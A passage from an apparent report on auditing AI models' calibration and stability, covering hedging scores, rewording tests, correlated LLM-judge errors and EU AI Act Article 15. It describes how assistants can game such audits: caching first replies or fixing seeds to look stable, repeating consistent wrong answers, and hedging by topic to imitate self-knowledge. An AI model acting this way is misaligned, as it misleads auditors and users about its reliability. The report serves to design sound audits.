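| Gemini 3 Flash, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to hedge | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to match its confidence to its agreement | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The revised score handles empty bands differently. Suppose a disagreement gate lets the assistant answer only when agreement is above 90%, and the assistant always words those answers correctly. The other nine bands are then empty. If the auditor fills each with 0.5, a common choice, the assistant's original score is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55, barely better than that of an assistant that is always certain. The revised score uses groups with equal numbers of replies and weights each group by the range of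 agreement it spans, so it covers only the range that the assistant uses. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original score but loses on the revised one.

The revised score has a different baseline for each product. If a product always reports the majority verdict on yes-or-no questions, agreement never falls below 50%. A product that also always sounds certain then scores 0.75 if agreement ranges from 50% to 100%. The auditor should calculate what a few constant replies would score on the same questions and publish those scores next to the result.

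Neither version measures whether answers are right. The 2025 study also left out abstentions because they contain no claim to score. Leaving them out made little difference there, since models declined at most 5% of the time, but abstention is the main thing to test in a product with a gate.

The score also depends on how researchers measure its two components. They usually have another language model rate decisiveness. In *MetaFaith*, the chosen rater's scores for short answers had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the method from the original 2024 study, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

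Confidence is harder to measure in models that reason at length. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in three ways for the same written reasoning. For a small DeepSeek model, the average cMFG* was 0.77 using activations, 0.78 using token probabilities and 0.66 using resampling. Outside auditors can usually use only resampling, so they shouldn't compare their result with a company's figure based on activations or token probabilities.

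### Stable for the wrong reasons

A product can look stable because it stores its first reply to each question or fixes the random seed. Long replies that are identical word for word are one clue, although greedy decoding can produce those too. The better test is to reword the question without changing the facts, for instance by adding a greeting or writing "Advil" instead of "ibuprofen", and see whether the answer stays the same.

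Rewording the question gets past a simple cache and changes the course of the random sampling. If the model's yes-share is 0.60 for every version, ten rewordings with a fixed seed should produce about six "yes" verdicts and four "no" verdicts, even though each version gets the same verdict whenever the auditor repeats it. A real sensitivity to wording could produce the same split, so the auditor may not be able to tell whether chance or wording caused it. In either case, the user shouldn't rely on an unqualified yes or no.

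Negating the question can show whether an assistant's answers are stable only because it leans towards "yes". The auditor should ask both versions repeatedly and compare how often each gets a "yes" or a "no", since one pair of contradictory answers could be an ordinary reversal.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the order of the options mattered by changing "Yes or No" in their prompt to "No or Yes". To avoid mistaking ordinary reversals for an effect of order, they looked only at the 331 probes that had received the same answer in all three original runs. The answer stayed the same on 328 of them. Two of the three changes were from "yes" to "no" and one was from "no" to "yes", so there was no sign of a general bias towards whichever option came first.

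This is good evidence that order didn't create the stable answers, but it is weak evidence about close questions. The comparison excluded the 65 probes that weren't unanimous, and a small effect is most likely to change the verdict on those. To test one of them individually, with an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the yes-share from 50% to 70%, an auditor would need about 90 runs in each order.

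An assistant can pass all these tests by repeating the same wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* used financial questions. Of the highly consistent wrong answers, 77.7% stayed the same in every altered version of the question, and 100% did when the researchers only shuffled the options. An audit therefore needs questions with known answers, however many rewordings it uses.

### Does the assistant hedge because it is unsure?

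An assistant could also pass by learning which topics usually call for caution. If its answers split more often on medical questions than on tax questions, hedging on every medical question will make hedges correlate with splits. Yona and colleagues warn of a similar shortcut, in which a model hedges whenever a question mentions something rare.

To check whether the assistant hedges because of a question's topic, an auditor can compare questions within one topic. Among questions about drug interactions, the assistant should hedge more often on those where its best guesses differ when it is asked again than on those where they agree. If it hedges equally often on both, its caution comes from the topic.

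The same hedge can also mean different things in different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how often resampled answers agreed with sentences containing phrases such as "I think". They used those rates to predict agreement on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. So an auditor who has checked what "probably" means in an assistant's medical replies should check again for its legal replies.

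A subtler imitation of self-knowledge could use details of the question that no topic label captures. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether their own stored knowledge or a contradicting passage in the prompt had more influence on their internal state. Choosing among three labels, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Simple classifiers that saw only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. The models' success was therefore not evidence that they had looked at their own states.

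Singh and colleagues found the same in another experiment, where models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels used to define one set of these activation-based labels, so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

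An auditor can use this control too. After collecting the best guesses, the auditor trains a simple classifier to predict from a question's text whether the assistant's answers will split, then tests it on new questions. If the assistant's hedges predict the splits no better than the classifier does, the hedges could come from the same surface features of the text.

Another model's votes provide a second control, because on the split appeals different models were mostly unstable on different questions. An assistant that responds to its own disagreement should hedge where its own answers split, even when another model's answers agree. If an assistant has only learned which questions look difficult, its hedging should predict both models' splits about equally well.

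Imitated hedges can still help users if they appear on the right questions. But they are more likely to fail on unfamiliar questions or after an update, so the auditor should repeat these checks with new questions and after each major release.

### When nobody knows the right answer

No auditor can read 12,000 replies closely, but several language models can help sort them into flat verdicts, hedged verdicts and abstentions, provided that people check a sample. Using the models to decide which verdicts are right is much riskier, because models often make the same mistakes.

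Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors were correlated in a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate leading models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

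The October 2026 study of financial questions supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were unrelated. An auditor who used one of them to check the other's answers would have approved many of those errors.

Judges can agree more often when they have less information. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges that graded how well AI agents used software tools. Two judges agreed 79.1% of the time when they could consult the right answers and 92.6% when they couldn't. The paper attributes the higher figure to prompts that steered the judges toward the same verdict, not to genuine consensus.

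*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three automated judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning. When rating how comprehensive an answer was, the automated judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did, with a reliability score of 0.41 against 0.09. But each automated judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human consensus. The low correlations are partly expected, because people who barely agree don't provide a clear standard. Even so, agreement among the automated judges can't replace a set of known correct answers.

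For questions without known answers, an audit can therefore report reversals, flat verdicts and abstentions, but not selective risk. Where answers exist but are hard to find, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The financial study similarly recommends checking a small labelled sample in each new field and publishing the error rate among answers that pass a consistency check.

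### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare their levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment.

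The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and helping courts research and interpret the law. A general assistant isn't on the list just because people ask it about medicines.

Article 15 sets no maximum reversal rate and doesn't require providers to resample questions or abstain when answers conflict. Read literally, it requires consistent accuracy and robustness, not the same verdict every time. A triage system could be right on 90% of cases every month while its verdicts on individual patients changed from run to run. To object under Article 15, an auditor would probably have to argue that such reversals make the system less accurate or robust than its purpose requires.
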